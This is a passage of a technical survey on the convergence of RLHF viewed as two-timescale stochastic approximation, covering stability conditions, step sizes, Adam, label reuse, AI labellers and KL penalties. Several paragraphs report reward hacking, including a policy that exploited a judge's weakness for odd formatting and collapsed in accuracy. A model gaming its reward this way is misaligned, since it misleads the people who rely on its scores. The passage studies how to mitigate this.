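*A stability criterion for two timescale stochastic approximation schemes* (Lakshminarayanan and Bhatnagar, 2017) gave the first sufficient conditions for parameters to stay bounded when there are two timescales. Deb and Bhatnagar generalise these conditions to any number of timescales. With two learners, the conditions have one part for the fast learner and one for the slow learner.

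The condition on the fast part rescales both sets of parameters together and takes the limit of h(cφ, cθ)/c as c grows. With θ fixed, the limiting equation must have a single equilibrium λ_∞(θ) that attracts solutions from every starting point. This equilibrium must be Lipschitz in θ and zero at θ = 0. The condition on the slow part substitutes this equilibrium for φ and takes the limit of g(cλ_∞(θ), cθ)/c. Solutions of the resulting equation for θ must return to the origin.

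The toy pair from the first section passes this test. Its equations are linear, so rescaling doesn't change them, and the slow equation is still dθ/dt = −2εθ.

The two-response example satisfies the conditions if both tables have weight decay. Without decay, the fast limit is zero, so λ_∞ does not exist. The policy's gradient also isn'tLipschitz, as in the three-response example without its ball. Decay on the reward table keeps the scores within a known range, so we can redefine g outside that range without affecting the run. The redefined g is Lipschitz, and its rescaled limit is the policy's decay term.

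#### The theorem of Mahadevan and colleagues

Mahadevan and colleagues prove that the parameters of a two-timescale algorithm stay bounded and converge when the noise is Markovian, meaning that each noise value may depend on the one before it. They don't use projection, and the noise may be unbounded. Their main application is TDC(λ), which estimates how well one policy would do from another policy's data.

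The central step is a bound on the fast learner. In the notation used here, on each run there is a constant K such that, for every n,

‖φ(n)‖ ≤ K(1 + max_{i≤n} ‖θ(i)‖).

The size of the reward model's parameters is therefore limited by the largest size the policy's parameters have reached so far. Earlier proofs used stronger assumptions or bounded one learner by the other's size at the same step. Mahadevan and colleagues couldn't establish that same-step bound with Markovian noise, but the weaker bound is enough because they also rescale by the largest size so far. Since this scaling factor never decreases, they can show that the rescaled run follows the limiting equation over the whole sequence, not just along a subsequence.

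The proof of the bound first shows that if φ is much larger than θ at the start of a stretch, the fast limiting equation pulls φ inward, and the combined size of the two is no larger at the end. The reward model's parameters therefore can't exceed the largest size the policy's parameters have reached so far by more than a constant factor. The proof then repeats the argument on the slow timescale. If the parameters were unbounded, the rescaled policy would follow an equation that returns to the origin, which contradicts the growth. Given boundedness, convergence follows from the usual ODE argument.

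The theorem doesn't cover a replay buffer, because it requires noise that neither φ nor θ affects. Treating the random numbers that drive sampling as the noise would meet this requirement, since their distribution is fixed, but it would violate another. The theorem also requires every individual update to be Lipschitz in the parameters for each value of the noise. With the random numbers held fixed, the sampled token switches abruptly from one word to another as θ changes, and the update jumps with it. The discreteness of text is therefore an obstacle here, although it doesn't harm the average gradient. The theorem can cover training on responses from a fixed distribution, as long as its other conditions hold.

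Deb and Bhatnagar's conditions already allow the noise from fresh on-policy comparisons, but replay requires a theorem that covers Markovian noise. According to Mahadevan and colleagues, earlier work on Markovian noise either projects the parameters or assumes that the fast learner doesn't affect the slow one. That assumption is false for a reward model.

### Projection, weight decay and reward clipping

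Projection, weight decay and reward clipping all restrict growth, but they change what training converges to in different ways. Another option is to replace the Bradley–Terry score with a bounded reward, such as each response's average win rate against a fixed source of responses. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose this to keep the KL penalty effective when one response always wins. The table gives the score gap that the policy ends up training on in the two-response example, with win rates measured against the uniform reference.

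| Treatment | First response always wins | First response wins 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | grows without limit | 1.39 |
| Projection of the reward table to length 5 | 7.07 | 1.39 |
| Weight decay of 0.01 on the reward table | 3.91 | 1.34 |
| Clipping each score to between −2 and 2 | 4.00 | 1.39 |
| Average win rate as the reward | 0.50 | 0.30 |

Projection does not change an equilibrium that lies inside the permitted region. If the equilibrium lies outside, the reward model stops at the boundary, and the gap there depends on the radius the engineers chose. They could choose a radius so large that no run would ever reach it. The boundedness condition would then hold without affecting training, but the guarantee might concern a point on the boundary that training never gets near.

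Singh, Borkar and Moulines (2026), in *Finite-Time Concentration and Convergence Rates for Projected Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation*, analyse a slow learner whose parameters are kept inside a bounded, flat-sided region by a projection. The noise may depend on those parameters, so the analysis can cover a replay buffer of limited size. They prove convergence to the resting points of the projected equation if some measure of the policy's error falls steadily along that equation's solutions. Those points may lie on the region's boundary. In their actor–critic application, the resulting policy is optimal only among the policies the projection allows.

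They also require the fast update to be a contraction on average, meaning it brings any two settings of φ closer together by at least a fixed proportion. A linear reward layer with weight decay can satisfy this. A deep network generally can't, because two settings near different minima move apart.

Weight decay moves every equilibrium, including those that were already finite. In the 80% case the shift is small, from 1.39 to 1.34. For separable data, the coefficient largely determines where the gap stops growing. The gap stops at 3.9 with a coefficient of 0.01, at 5.8 with 0.001 and at 7.8 with 0.0001. Soudry and colleagues also note that a fixed penalty generally changes the direction of the weights, so decay can change which of two unlabelled responses scores higher. For a pretrained policy, engineers can pull the weights towards their starting values instead of towards zero. The Borkar–Meyn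 test gives the same result for both, because the offset vanishes under rescaling.

**Reward clipping** limits the scores that the policy receives but leaves the reward model's parameters φ free to grow, so the boundedness condition still fails for φ. The policy can settle once the scores pass the clipping limits. Clipping also erases differences above the ceiling. If two responses score 3 and 5, a ceiling of 2 makes their rewards equal, and training no longer favors the better one. A smooth, saturating function keeps their order but shrinks the difference.

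*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) provides some evidence that limiting the reward helps in practice. Lowering the reward ceiling during PPO training substantially reduced reward hacking. Raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 had a similar effect, lowering the learned reward but improving the policy's win rate. These experiments measure policy quality and don't test whether parameters stay bounded.

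Another option is to change the reward model's loss. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) adds a KL term that rules out optima at infinity and resists further growth of the score gap as the predicted preference approaches certainty. The paper concludes that this prevents over-optimisation of the reward model. A finite optimum does prevent endless growth, but a reward model with finite scores can still rank responses wrongly.

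If the data are separable and nothing limits the reward model's parameters, the convergence guarantee does not apply, because the fast learner has no equilibrium to track. Weight decay is an easy fix when gradients are bounded, but deep networks without normalisation may also need a limit on the size of each update. The guarantee then applies to the regularised problem. If one response is always preferred, the weight decay coefficient the engineers choose determines how strongly the policy favours that response.

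## Step sizes, run length and a limited supply of human labels

The step-size condition concerns infinite sums and the limit of b(n)/a(n), so no finite run can strictly violate it. The practical question is how much progress the two learners make before the human labels run out.

### How far 200,000 labels go

Asghari and colleagues used up to 200,000 choices in batches of 64, or 3,125 batches. Suppose each learner takes one step per batch, with step sizes a(n) = n^(−0.6) for the reward model and b(n) = 1/n for the policy. This schedule meets every requirement. By the end, the step sizes sum to about 60 for the reward model and about 8.6 for the policy, and these sums are the lengths of time for which each has followed its ODE. The ratio b(n)/a(n) has fallen from 1 to 0.04. Reducing it to 0.01 would take 100,000 batches, or 6.4 million labels.

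Whether 8.6 units are enough depends on the problem. Take two responses with rewards 1 and 0, a uniform reference and β = 0.1, and give a table policy the exact scores from the start. The best policy has log-odds of 10, which means that it writes the better response 99.995% of the time. The log-odds v follow

dv/dt = 2p(1 − p)(1 − 0.1v),

where p is the probability of the better response. After 8.6 units, v is only about 2.3 and p is about 91%. Progress slows because p(1 − p) shrinks as the policy becomes confident. With steps of 1/n, reaching v = 9 would take more than 10^10,000 updates. The theorem is right that this policy converges, but nobody will see it happen. The unfinished policy still earns 0.91 of a possible 1, so a run can be useful long before it has converged.

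Finite-time bounds are more informative than the limit. For updates that are linear in the parameters, Dalal and colleagues show that with step sizes of n^(−0.6) and n^(−0.9), the fast learner's error shrinks roughly like n^(−0.3) and the slow learner's like n^(−0.45). After 3,125 steps these factors are about 0.09 and 0.03, but the bounds multiply each by a constant that depends on the problem. The bounds also cover step sizes whose squares add up to infinity, so the requirement that this sum be finite isn't essential here.

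Nonlinear updates are harder, and *Fast Nonlinear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (Doan, 2024) gives n^(−2/3) as the usual rate for their mean squared error. Averaging each learner's noisy updates before applying them improves the rate to 1/n. Both rates assume strong monotonicity, a condition much like the contraction that Singh and colleagues require, so they generally don't cover deep networks either.

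Dalal and colleagues remark that convergence rates alone would favor a single timescale with steps of about 1/n. They leave open what provable benefit two timescales offer, though in the toy pair from the first section the benefit is stability.

### Constant steps and fixed ratios

Many engineers keep learning rates constant or stop lowering them before they reach zero. With a constant rate, the effect of the starting point decays exponentially, but the sampling noise never averages out, so the parameters keep fluctuating around the equilibrium instead of converging to it.

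Lamouri, Baudry and Gast (2026), in *The Bias of Nonlinear Two-Time-scale Stochastic Approximation under Constant Step-Sizes*, bound the size of this neighbourhood. In the notation used here, the mean squared tracking error and the policy's mean squared distance from θ∗ are both at most of order

a + b²/a².

The first term is sampling noise in the reward model. The second comes from lag, because the policy keeps moving λ(θ) and the reward model trails it by an amount proportional to b/a. With a = 0.01 and b = 0.001, both terms are 0.01. Slowing the policy by another factor of ten almost removes the lag term but only halves the total. After that, only reducing a helps.

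The noise assumption suits RLHF quite well, because the noise may be a Markov chain with finitely many states whose transition probabilities depend on both learners' parameters. It can therefore represent responses sampled from the current policy, or a buffer of recent ones. The other assumptions are stricter. The parameters must stay in a bounded region, the reward model's update must be strongly monotone, and the slow equation must pull the policy towards θ∗ with a strength at least proportional to its distance from θ∗.

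A very slow policy can average out the reward model's noise when both updates are linear, but may not when they are nonlinear. In the linear case, Kwon, Dotson and colleagues (2024), in *Two-Timescale Linear Stochastic Approximation*, find that each learner's variance depends only on its own step size. Lamouri and colleagues construct a nonlinear example in which the error is of order a, the reward model's step size, even though the policy's step size b is much smaller. Constant step sizes also bias the average parameter values. For the linear case, Kwon and colleagues recommend averaging the late iterates to reduce the variance and extrapolating to reduce the bias.

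If a and b shrink together in a fixed ratio, the term b²/a² in the bound stays constant. However, Lamouri and colleagues prove that their bound has the right order only when b is at most a^(3/2). Near an equilibrium, a fixed ratio can do much better than the bound, because the policy slows down as it approaches θ∗ and the reward model has less and less change to track.

Fiez and Ratliff (2020), in *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria*, study how the ratio of the fast learner's rate to the slow learner's affects convergence when the two have opposed objectives. They consider points where the slow learner does best locally, given that the fast learner will respond. If such a point is strict, nearby runs converge to it whenever the ratio exceeds some finite value. That value depends on the point, so no ratio is safe in every case. Any other resting point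 becomes unstable once the ratio is large enough. A reward model is not the policy's opponent, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to RLHF, but the toy pair behaves in the same way and spirals outwards if the slow learner becomes the faster one.

Results for equal or proportional speeds vary in strength. Heusel and colleagues cite theorems that guarantee only that the parameters keep returning to a neighbourhood of the solution, and that neighbourhood can be very large. Actor–critic proofs give stronger guarantees. *On the Convergence of Single-Timescale Actor-Critic* (2024) shows that when both step sizes fall like n^(−2/3), the policy's shortfall from the optimum falls like n^(−1/3). *Achieving ε^(−2) Sample Complexity for Single-Loop Actor-Critic under Minimal Assumptions* (2026) keeps the two step sizes in a fixed ratio and also covers constant steps, which leave an error proportional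 to the step size. But an actor–critic system observes its rewards, whereas in RLHF the fast learner has to estimate the reward.

With constant step sizes, the theory therefore guarantees only convergence near the limit. If the ratio between the two step sizes is fixed, it guarantees local convergence, provided the step sizes are far enough apart for the problem, and nothing otherwise.

### What Adam changes

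Most of this theory assumes plain gradient steps, but Asghari and colleagues, like most builders of language models, use a variant of the Adam optimiser. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient g and a running average v of its square:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

The parameter then moves by the step size times m/√v. The memory parameters β₁ and β₂ have nothing to do with the KL penalty.

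Heusel and colleagues prove a convergence theorem for Adam and argue that it carries over to two timescales. The theorem requires β₁ and β₂ to approach 1 as the steps shrink, so that the averages cover more and more past gradients. It also assumes that the average squared gradient, v, doesn't change during training, so dividing by √v only rescales the parameters.

Neither assumption holds in normal practice. *Adam symmetry theorem* (Dereich, Do and colleagues, 2025) lists the disclosed pretraining settings of prominent language models. The most common choice is a fixed β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, which gives the averages a memory of roughly 10 and 20 steps. Most of the learning rates end between a tenth and a hundredth of their peak, not at zero. A policy's squared gradients are not stationary either, because they shrink as the policy becomes confident.

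With fixed memory parameters, Adam can converge to the wrong point even if the step sizes go to zero. Dereich and colleagues study a very simple problem, finding the average of random data that take two values. Adam converges to the average for every batch size if and only if the data are symmetrically distributed. Asymmetry matters because a rare, large gradient also raises v when it arrives, so it counts for less than it should.

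Adam can settle on the wrong score gap when preference labels are asymmetric, as they usually are. Suppose people prefer the first of two responses 80% of the time, so the correct gap is log 4, or 1.39. If Adam had no memory (β₁ = β₂ = 0) and saw one label per step, every update would have the same length, so the gap would rise four times as often as it fell and would grow forever. With β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, it settles at about 1.45. With 64 labels per step, the error is only about 0.001. This fits Dereich and colleagues' general result that, for strongly convex problems, the bias is of order (1 − β₂) divided by the batch size. They estimate that, with β₂ = 0.95 and batches of 32, ordinary sampling noise hides the bias until the learning rate falls below about 1/400,000.

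Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules*, find a similar division for non-convex objectives. If β₂ is above a threshold and β₁ is below √β₂, Adam converges to a neighbourhood of the stationary points. If β₂ is too small, Adam can diverge to infinity. They recommend raising β₂ when batches are small, because the threshold rises as batches get smaller.

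These results concern one learner with a fixed objective. *On the Convergence of Adam-Type Algorithm for Bilevel Optimization under Unbounded Smoothness* (2025) treats two coupled problems, but its proof requires the weight on each new gradient to shrink with the square of the target accuracy. An accuracy of 1% would require a weight on the order of 0.0001, compared with the usual 0.1.

Heusel and colleagues mention another route, Karmakar and Bhatnagar's theorem, whose extra state Z could hold Adam's running averages. If the step sizes go to zero and the remaining conditions hold, the learners follow Adam's average update instead of the gradient. *Convergence rates for the Adam optimizer* (2024) calls this average update the Adam vector field and shows that its zeros are typically not stationary points of the objective. The attractor conditions would have to hold for this new field, and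 that doesn't follow from their holding for the original one. AdamW adds weight decay, and Asghari and colleagues also clip the gradients first, so their average update differs again.

Adam weakens the guarantee even when β₂ is large enough for the batch size, because the limit is slightly biased, and the guarantee no longer holds if β₂ is too small. Engineers can check for this bias by repeating the end of a run with a larger β₂ or larger batches and seeing whether the scores settle at different values.

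### Which learner is really fast

The theorem assumes that the reward model is the fast learner. In RLHF this is doubtful, because the reward model learns from human labels, which are slow and expensive to collect, while the policy can write responses and update against the current scores as often as engineers like. Published schedules show how many updates a policy takes before the reward model changes:

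| Schedule | New labels for each version of the reward model | Policy updates against that version |
|---|---|---|
| Asghari and colleagues, offline | 200,000, used once | about 3,100 |
| Asghari and colleagues, periodic | 25,600 | hundreds |
| Asghari and colleagues, online | 64 | 2 |
| Wolf and colleagues | one of four rounds | a complete training run |

In the periodic schedule and in Wolf and colleagues' schedule, the policy and the reward model each train for a long stretch while the other stays fixed, so neither is slow in the theorem's sense. This full alternation caused the flips between short and long answers in the earlier length example. The online schedule comes closest to what the theorem assumes.

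Heusel and colleagues point out that what matters is how much one learner's updates disturb the other. This depends on the loss functions, the architectures and the size of the gradients, not just on step counts and learning rates. A generator with a much larger learning rate than its discriminator may still disturb it very little.

A direct test is to freeze the policy occasionally and keep fitting a copy of the reward model to fresh comparisons until its loss on held-out labels stops falling. If the score differences between current responses change by only a small amount compared with β, the reward model was keeping up with the policy. β sets the scale because the best policy depends on the scores divided by β. The test uses up labels, so engineers with few labels can't run it often.

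#### If the policy is faster

Learning can still converge when the order is reversed. Bhatnagar, Borkar and Guin (2022), in *Actor-Critic or Critic-Actor?*, study the reversal for actor–critic learning with tables. In the usual order, the critic evaluates the current policy almost completely before the policy changes, which resembles policy iteration. In the reversed order, the policy is always nearly the best one for the critic's current estimates, and those estimates improve slowly. This resembles value iteration. The researchers prove that the reversed order converges to a nearly optimal policy, and in their experiments it matched the usual order in accuracy and computing effort. *Improving Sample Complexity of Critic-Actor Algorithms* (2025) gives step sizes with which the reversed order matches the sample complexity of single-timescale actor–critic.

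The same exchange is possible in RLHF. A fast policy would settle at the best policy for the current scores, which we can call μ(φ), and the reward model would slowly follow

dφ/dt = h(φ, μ(φ)).

Reversing the order doesn't change the pair's resting points, because both average updates must still be zero there, but it can affect whether a run approaches them. In the length example, the argument for slow policy updates also works in the reversed order, so the reward model's weight w still goes to zero from any starting point, but the toy pair diverges.

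A mirrored version of the theorem would need μ(φ) to be a single attracting point that changes gradually with φ. A tabular policy with a KL penalty of weight β meets this requirement. Its optimal logits are the reference logits plus 1/β times the reward model's scores, so they are unique once we fix an additive constant, and they move at most 1/β times as far as the scores. When β is small, a slight change in the scores can move the optimal logits a long way, so the reward model has to change correspondingly slowly.

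Bilevel methods adopt this order deliberately, treating policy training as an inner problem to be solved at least approximately for each setting of an outer variable, such as the parameters of a reward. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* adds an entropy bonus, which rewards varied behaviour, to the inner problem. This gives the problem a form of the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition, an inequality under which a small gradient implies a nearly optimal objective. In bilevel methods, the outer update also accounts for how the policy will respond to it. Ordinary reward fitting does not, so updating the policy faster than the reward model does not by itself turn RLHF into a bilevel method.

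The guarantee as usually stated does not apply when the policy learns faster than the reward model. A version with the two roles swapped may apply instead, but only if the policy's best response is unique and stable. Neither version applies under full alternation.

### Using the same labels again

With only 64 new labels per round, engineers can make the reward model learn faster either by giving it larger steps, which make its updates noisier, or by using each label several times.

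Reusing labels changes the problem that the theorem describes. If engineers draw each batch at random from a fixed set of labels, the noise condition holds for that set, but not for the population of labels that people might have given. If 78 out of 100 labellers happened to prefer a response that 73% of people prefer, every pass over the data repeats that error of five percentage points, and further training on the same labels does not average it out.

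Most engineers shuffle the labels and go through them in order instead of drawing them independently. The next batch then depends on which labels remain, so the noise doesn't average to zero given the past, but the deviations cancel by the end of each pass. Zhang and colleagues prove their results for Adam under both kinds of sampling. Either way, the reward model approaches the best fit to the sample if one exists, which it may not when some responses win every comparison.

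For a single pair of responses, the gap between this fit and the truth is easy to calculate. Let the true reward gap be 1, so people prefer the better response with probability p = 0.73. The standard error of the fitted gap after n labels is about

1/√(n · p(1 − p)),

which is 0.23 for 100 labels. The policy's log-odds are the gap divided by β. At β = 0.1, one standard error therefore changes the log-odds by about 2.3 and the odds by a factor of nearly ten.

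In this case the policy barely changes, because the correct odds are already 22,000 to 1. Close comparisons are affected much more. If the true gap is 0.1, the correct policy at β = 0.1 writes the better response 73% of the time. With 100 labels the standard error is 0.20, and an error of that size lowers this rate to 27% or raises it to 95%. In about 27% of samples, a majority of the 100 labellers prefers the worse response, and the policy then favours it.

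Halving β doubles the effect of a given error, so keeping the policy equally accurate takes four times as many labels. For the pair with a gap of 1, reducing the standard error of the log-odds to 0.5 at β = 0.1 would take about 2,000 labels. Real datasets have far fewer labels per pair. Asghari and colleagues, for example, used 200,000 different training prompts with one label each. The reward model therefore has to learn from prompts that appear similar, which reduces the random error where they really are similar and adds a systematic error where they aren't.

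Using each label only once preserves the noise condition for the population but doesn't add information. A hundred labels leave about the same uncertainty after one careful pass as after a thousand passes, so there is little point in reducing the optimisation error far below the sampling error. Once the fitted gap is within, say, 0.05 of the best fit to the sample, further passes correct an error much smaller than the sampling error of 0.23.

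Engineers can measure this error in a network by refitting the reward model several times, each time to a random resample of the labels, and dividing the spread of the resulting score differences by β. If this ratio is above 1 for many pairs of responses that the policy writes, the final policy depends a good deal on which people happened to answer.

A fixed set of labels weakens the guarantee. If the other conditions hold, joint training still converges, but to the policy that fits the sampled labels.

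### Labels from another model

An AI labeller removes the shortage of labels. For example, Asghari and colleagues used a simulator that is built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and samples its choices from Bradley–Terry probabilities. Engineers can generate as many fresh labels for the current policy's responses as their compute allows, so the noise condition holds and the reward model can become the fast learner.

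Using an AI labeller changes the equilibrium, because the reward model now converges to the AI labeller's scores instead of people's. Suppose people slightly prefer a short answer to a long one, by a gap of 0.1, but the AI labeller adds 0.3 to the long answer's score. At β = 0.1, people's preferences would lead to a policy that writes the long answer 27% of the time. The AI labeller's scores would lead to one that writes it 88% of the time, and more AI labels would only bring the policy closer to 88%.

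The theorem's condition on labels therefore still holds, but its guarantee is about the AI labeller's preferences. Whether AI labels are the better choice depends on the size of their bias. For a close pair, n human labels have a standard error of about 2/√n, which falls to 0.3 when n is about 45. Unlimited AI labels with a bias of 0.3 would therefore typically be more accurate for this pair only when there are fewer than about 45 human labels. Engineers can estimate the bias by collecting human labels for a sample of the current policy's responses and comparing them with the AI labeller's probabilities. They would need to repeat this during training, because a policy that learns from the AI labeller will tend to write more of the responses that the labeller overrates.

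## What a KL penalty repairs and what it leaves open

A KL penalty keeps the policy close to its reference. It also changes how the policy converges, because the penalized objective has exactly one best policy, whereas the original objective may have many, or none that the policy can reach. How much this helps depends on the penalty coefficient β, whether the reference stays fixed, and how the code computes the penalty.

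### The best policy for a given reward

Take a single prompt and a fixed reward r(y), and define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β).

Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective E[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) makes the reference cancel:

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The divergence in the second is zero if π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the only optimal policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives this form for any reward with an upper limit and any reference policy that gives every response nonzero probability.

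Engineers can also use the formula to test for convergence. At π*, the quantity r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) equals β log Z for every response. If it varies a lot compared with β across a batch of responses to one prompt, the policy is still far from π*.

If a program marks answers right or wrong and there is no penalty, every policy that writes only correct answers earns the maximum, whether it produces one distinct answer or a thousand. The penalty leaves a single optimum, in which equally good answers keep the proportions they had in the reference. Dymetman shows that as β goes to zero, π* approaches the reference restricted to correct answers.

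**No response disappears.** If the highest and lowest rewards differ by R, then

π*(y) ≥ π_ref(y) e^(−R/β).

This also preserves the coverage that the reward model needs.

**The policy responds gradually to new scores.** The formula for π* is a softmax of the scores divided by β, shifted by the reference's log-probabilities. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) proves that dividing by β gives the softmax a Lipschitz constant of 1/(2β), and that no smaller constant works. So if the vector of scores moves a distance d, the probabilities move at most d/(2β). The constant is 5 at β = 0.1 and 500 at β = 0.001. A related bound is more useful for language models, which have an enormous number of possible responses. If no score changes by more than δ, the total probability of any set of responses changes by at most δ/(2β).

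Suppose a prompt has two possible responses with equal scores and equal probability under the reference policy, and a reward-model update raises one score by 0.01 and lowers the other by 0.01. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy's probability for the higher-scoring response rises from 50% to 55%. At β = 0.001, it rises to more than 99.9999%. The optimal policy at β = 0.001 is still Lipschitz in the theorem's sense, but the reward model would have to be almost noiseless for this target to stay steady.

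### The cost of a small β

The lower limit on probabilities shrinks exponentially as 1/β grows. In the three-response example, lowering β from 1 to 0.1 reduces the worst response's probability from 9% to about 2 × 10⁻⁹. At the optimum of a tabular policy, the objective's curvature with respect to one response's logit is βπ(1 − π), which is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ for the worst response. The objective is nearly flat in that direction, so an error in the logit persists almost indefinitely.

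A wrong logit for a response that nobody sees does no harm in itself, but it becomes a problem when the reward model's scores change. Suppose the reward model first scores response B above response A by 1, and after further labels scores A above B by 1. At β = 0.1, a fully trained policy starts with log-odds of −10 for A and should move to +10. By the same equation as in the earlier 3,125-batch schedule, a tabular policy needs about 5,800 units of time to return to even odds, while that whole schedule lasted 8.6 units. At β = 1, the policy starts at −1 and needs 1.5 units. The best policy is a Lipschitz function of the scores in both cases, but only the policy with the larger β could follow it in a real run.

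### Convergence rates for tables and for networks

*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) proves convergence rates for tabular policies, assuming exact gradients. The shortfall from the best policy falls like 1/t without regularisation, and exponentially with an entropy bonus. An entropy bonus is the same as a KL penalty with a uniform reference, apart from a constant.

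Their proof uses a form of the PL condition from the previous section,

J(π*) − J(π) ≤ C ‖∇J‖².

When the policy follows the gradient, its shortfall decreases at a rate of ‖∇J‖², which is at least the shortfall divided by C. The shortfall therefore falls at least as fast as e^(−t/C). But C varies with the policy, and its upper bound is proportional to 1/p², where p is the smallest probability the policy gives to any response. The proof therefore also has to show that p stays above some positive level throughout training. With p = 2 × 10⁻⁹, 1/p² is about 2 × 10¹⁷. The bound is pessimistic, but because it can be this large, we can conclude little about a run at small β from a guarantee of exponential convergence.

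Chen, Šiška and Szpruch (2026), in *Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs*, extend the result to log-linear policies, whose logits are weighted sums of fixed features. They assume exact gradients and features rich enough to express the values of all actions. They also need the KL divergence to grow without limit as the weights grow, which keeps the weights bounded. A language model with finitely many responses can't meet this requirement. Even a policy that always writes the same response y has a divergence of only −log π_ref(y), which is 1.10 in the three-response example. The penalty therefore stays bounded however large the logits get, so another argument is needed to show that the weights stay bounded.

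*Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) also studies log-linear policies, with a fixed reference and a true reward that is linear in the same features. If the training prompts cover the features well enough, all stationary points of the training objective are equally good. The optimisation part of the paper's bound falls like T^(−1/4) over T steps of gradient ascent. With stochastic gradients it falls like T^(−1/8), so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred million times as many steps.

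None of this carries over to the parameters θ of a deep network. The penalty makes the best distribution, π*, unique, but gradient steps update θ. Some changes to θ can have little or no effect on the distribution, and there may be no θ that produces π*.

Even a small network can have a zero gradient at a policy that is far from the best one. Suppose the log-odds of two responses are the product uv of two weights, as in a small two-layer network. At u = v = 0 the gradient is zero whatever the rewards are. The policy there is uniform, which can be far from the best one, and then no constant C satisfies the PL inequality at that point. Noise would usually push a run away from it, but the proof no longer works.

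If the network can't represent π*, the optimum is the representable policy with the smallest divergence from π*, and there may be several. This happens in the earlier length example if people dislike the medium answer, so that the true rewards are (1, 0, 1). At β = 0.1, the best unrestricted policy splits its probability almost evenly between the short and the long answer. A policy with the single parameter v, which can only tilt towards one end, has two equally good optima, near v = 10 and v = −10. At each, the policy gives one answer more than 99.99% of the time. If the short answer's reward is 0.9 instead of 1, the short-answer optimum is worse than the long-answer one but is still a local optimum. A policy that an earlier reward model had already pushed to v = −1 would converge to it.

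Dymetman argues that this is why reinforcement learning on right-or-wrong rewards so often reduces variety. In his toy case with five outputs, three of them correct, one candidate policy is correct 93% of the time and keeps nearly the reference's balance among the correct outputs. Another is correct 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single output. The second candidate scores higher on the penalised objective when β is below about 0.064. Lowering β therefore does not bring a model limited to such candidates closer to the reference restricted to correct answers, although that is the limit when the policy can be any distribution.

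The reward model can also make the objective flat. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves, for general autoregressive policies with a KL penalty, a lower bound on the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount. The bound scales as the inverse cube root of the variance of the reward model's scores under the initial policy, so training is slow when the reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the policy writes, even if it ranks every pair correctly.

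### The reward model's own problems

The KL penalty appears only in the policy's update. It affects the reward model only through the responses that labellers see, so it can't determine which reward model is learned when several fit the labels equally well. It also doesn't stop score gaps from growing on separable data, and as they grow, the penalty gradually loses its effect.

The KL penalty doesn't correct the scores either. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics, with a language model of the same size as the judge. The judge saw the correct answers but could be fooled by odd formatting. Accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9% without a penalty and rose to 55.5% with one. When a fixed rule checked the answers instead, accuracy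 reached about 72% with or without the penalty. So the penalty prevented a collapse but did not make up for the unreliable judge.

In a smaller model with rule-based rewards, the KL penalty lowered accuracy from 52% to 44% because it kept the policy near the reference even though the reward could be trusted. Ackermann and colleagues got better results than the KL penalty in all of these cases by penalising the squared length of the policy's gradient. They argue that reward models tend to be wrong at sharp peaks of the score, and that their penalty steers the policy away from those peaks. They prove this only for continuous actions and a smooth true reward.

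### A reference that moves

Many systems update the reference policy during training. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that the KL term comes to dominate the loss in long runs, so its training recipe periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the policy and restarts the optimiser.

If the policy trains to its optimum before every reset, each round multiplies the previous policy by e^(r/β) and renormalises. After k rounds,

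π_k(y) ∝ π_ref(y) e^(k·r(y)/β).

Ackermann and colleagues point out that this is the best policy for the original reference with a penalty of β/k. In the three-response example at β = 1, the top response has probability 0.665 after one full optimisation and 0.993 after five. If the resets continue forever, its probability approaches 1 and the logits grow without limit. The policy then has no fixed target, so the attractor condition fails.

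When the reward model also changes between rounds, the exponent becomes (r₁ + … + r_k)/β, the sum of all the reward models' scores divided by β. A response that the first reward model overrated by 1 therefore keeps an extra 1/β in its log-odds until a later reward model underrates it. With a fixed reference, the target would no longer contain that error once a later reward model scored the response correctly.

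Resets can still improve the policy. In summarisation experiments judged by a larger reward model, Ackermann and colleagues found that resetting every 200 steps raised the win rate of a one-billion-parameter Pythia model from 62% to 78%. Resetting made no real difference for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. In the Pythia experiments, no fixed β matched the resets. Lowering β to β/k in round k, without moving the reference, helped, but less than resetting did. The closed form doesn't predict this gap, which Ackermann and colleagues attribute to training passing through flatter regions where the reward model is more accurate. Another possible reason is that their code puts the KL estimate in the loss, which may not produce the penalty that the closed form assumes.

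The guarantee depends only on the last reset of the reference. If engineers eventually stop resetting it, the reference stays fixed and the policy has a target again.

Some methods update the reference policy with every batch. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) penalises its GRPO baseline for diverging from the policy that generated the current batch. Without this penalty, the baseline's error increased during training when rewards were sparse. Such a penalty limits how far one batch can move the policy. Its gradient is zero when the policy and the reference coincide, so it can't create a resting point that the reward alone would not have.

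The same is true of the moving-average anchor that Asghari and colleagues use. Suppose a tabular policy is always at its optimum for the current anchor, and the anchor's logits move a fraction κ of the way towards the policy's at each step. For two responses whose scores differ by 1, the policy's log-odds exceed the anchor's by 1/β, so both grow by κ/β per step without limit. In practice the policy lags behind its optimum as its gradient shrinks, and a short run may end long before the growth does any harm.

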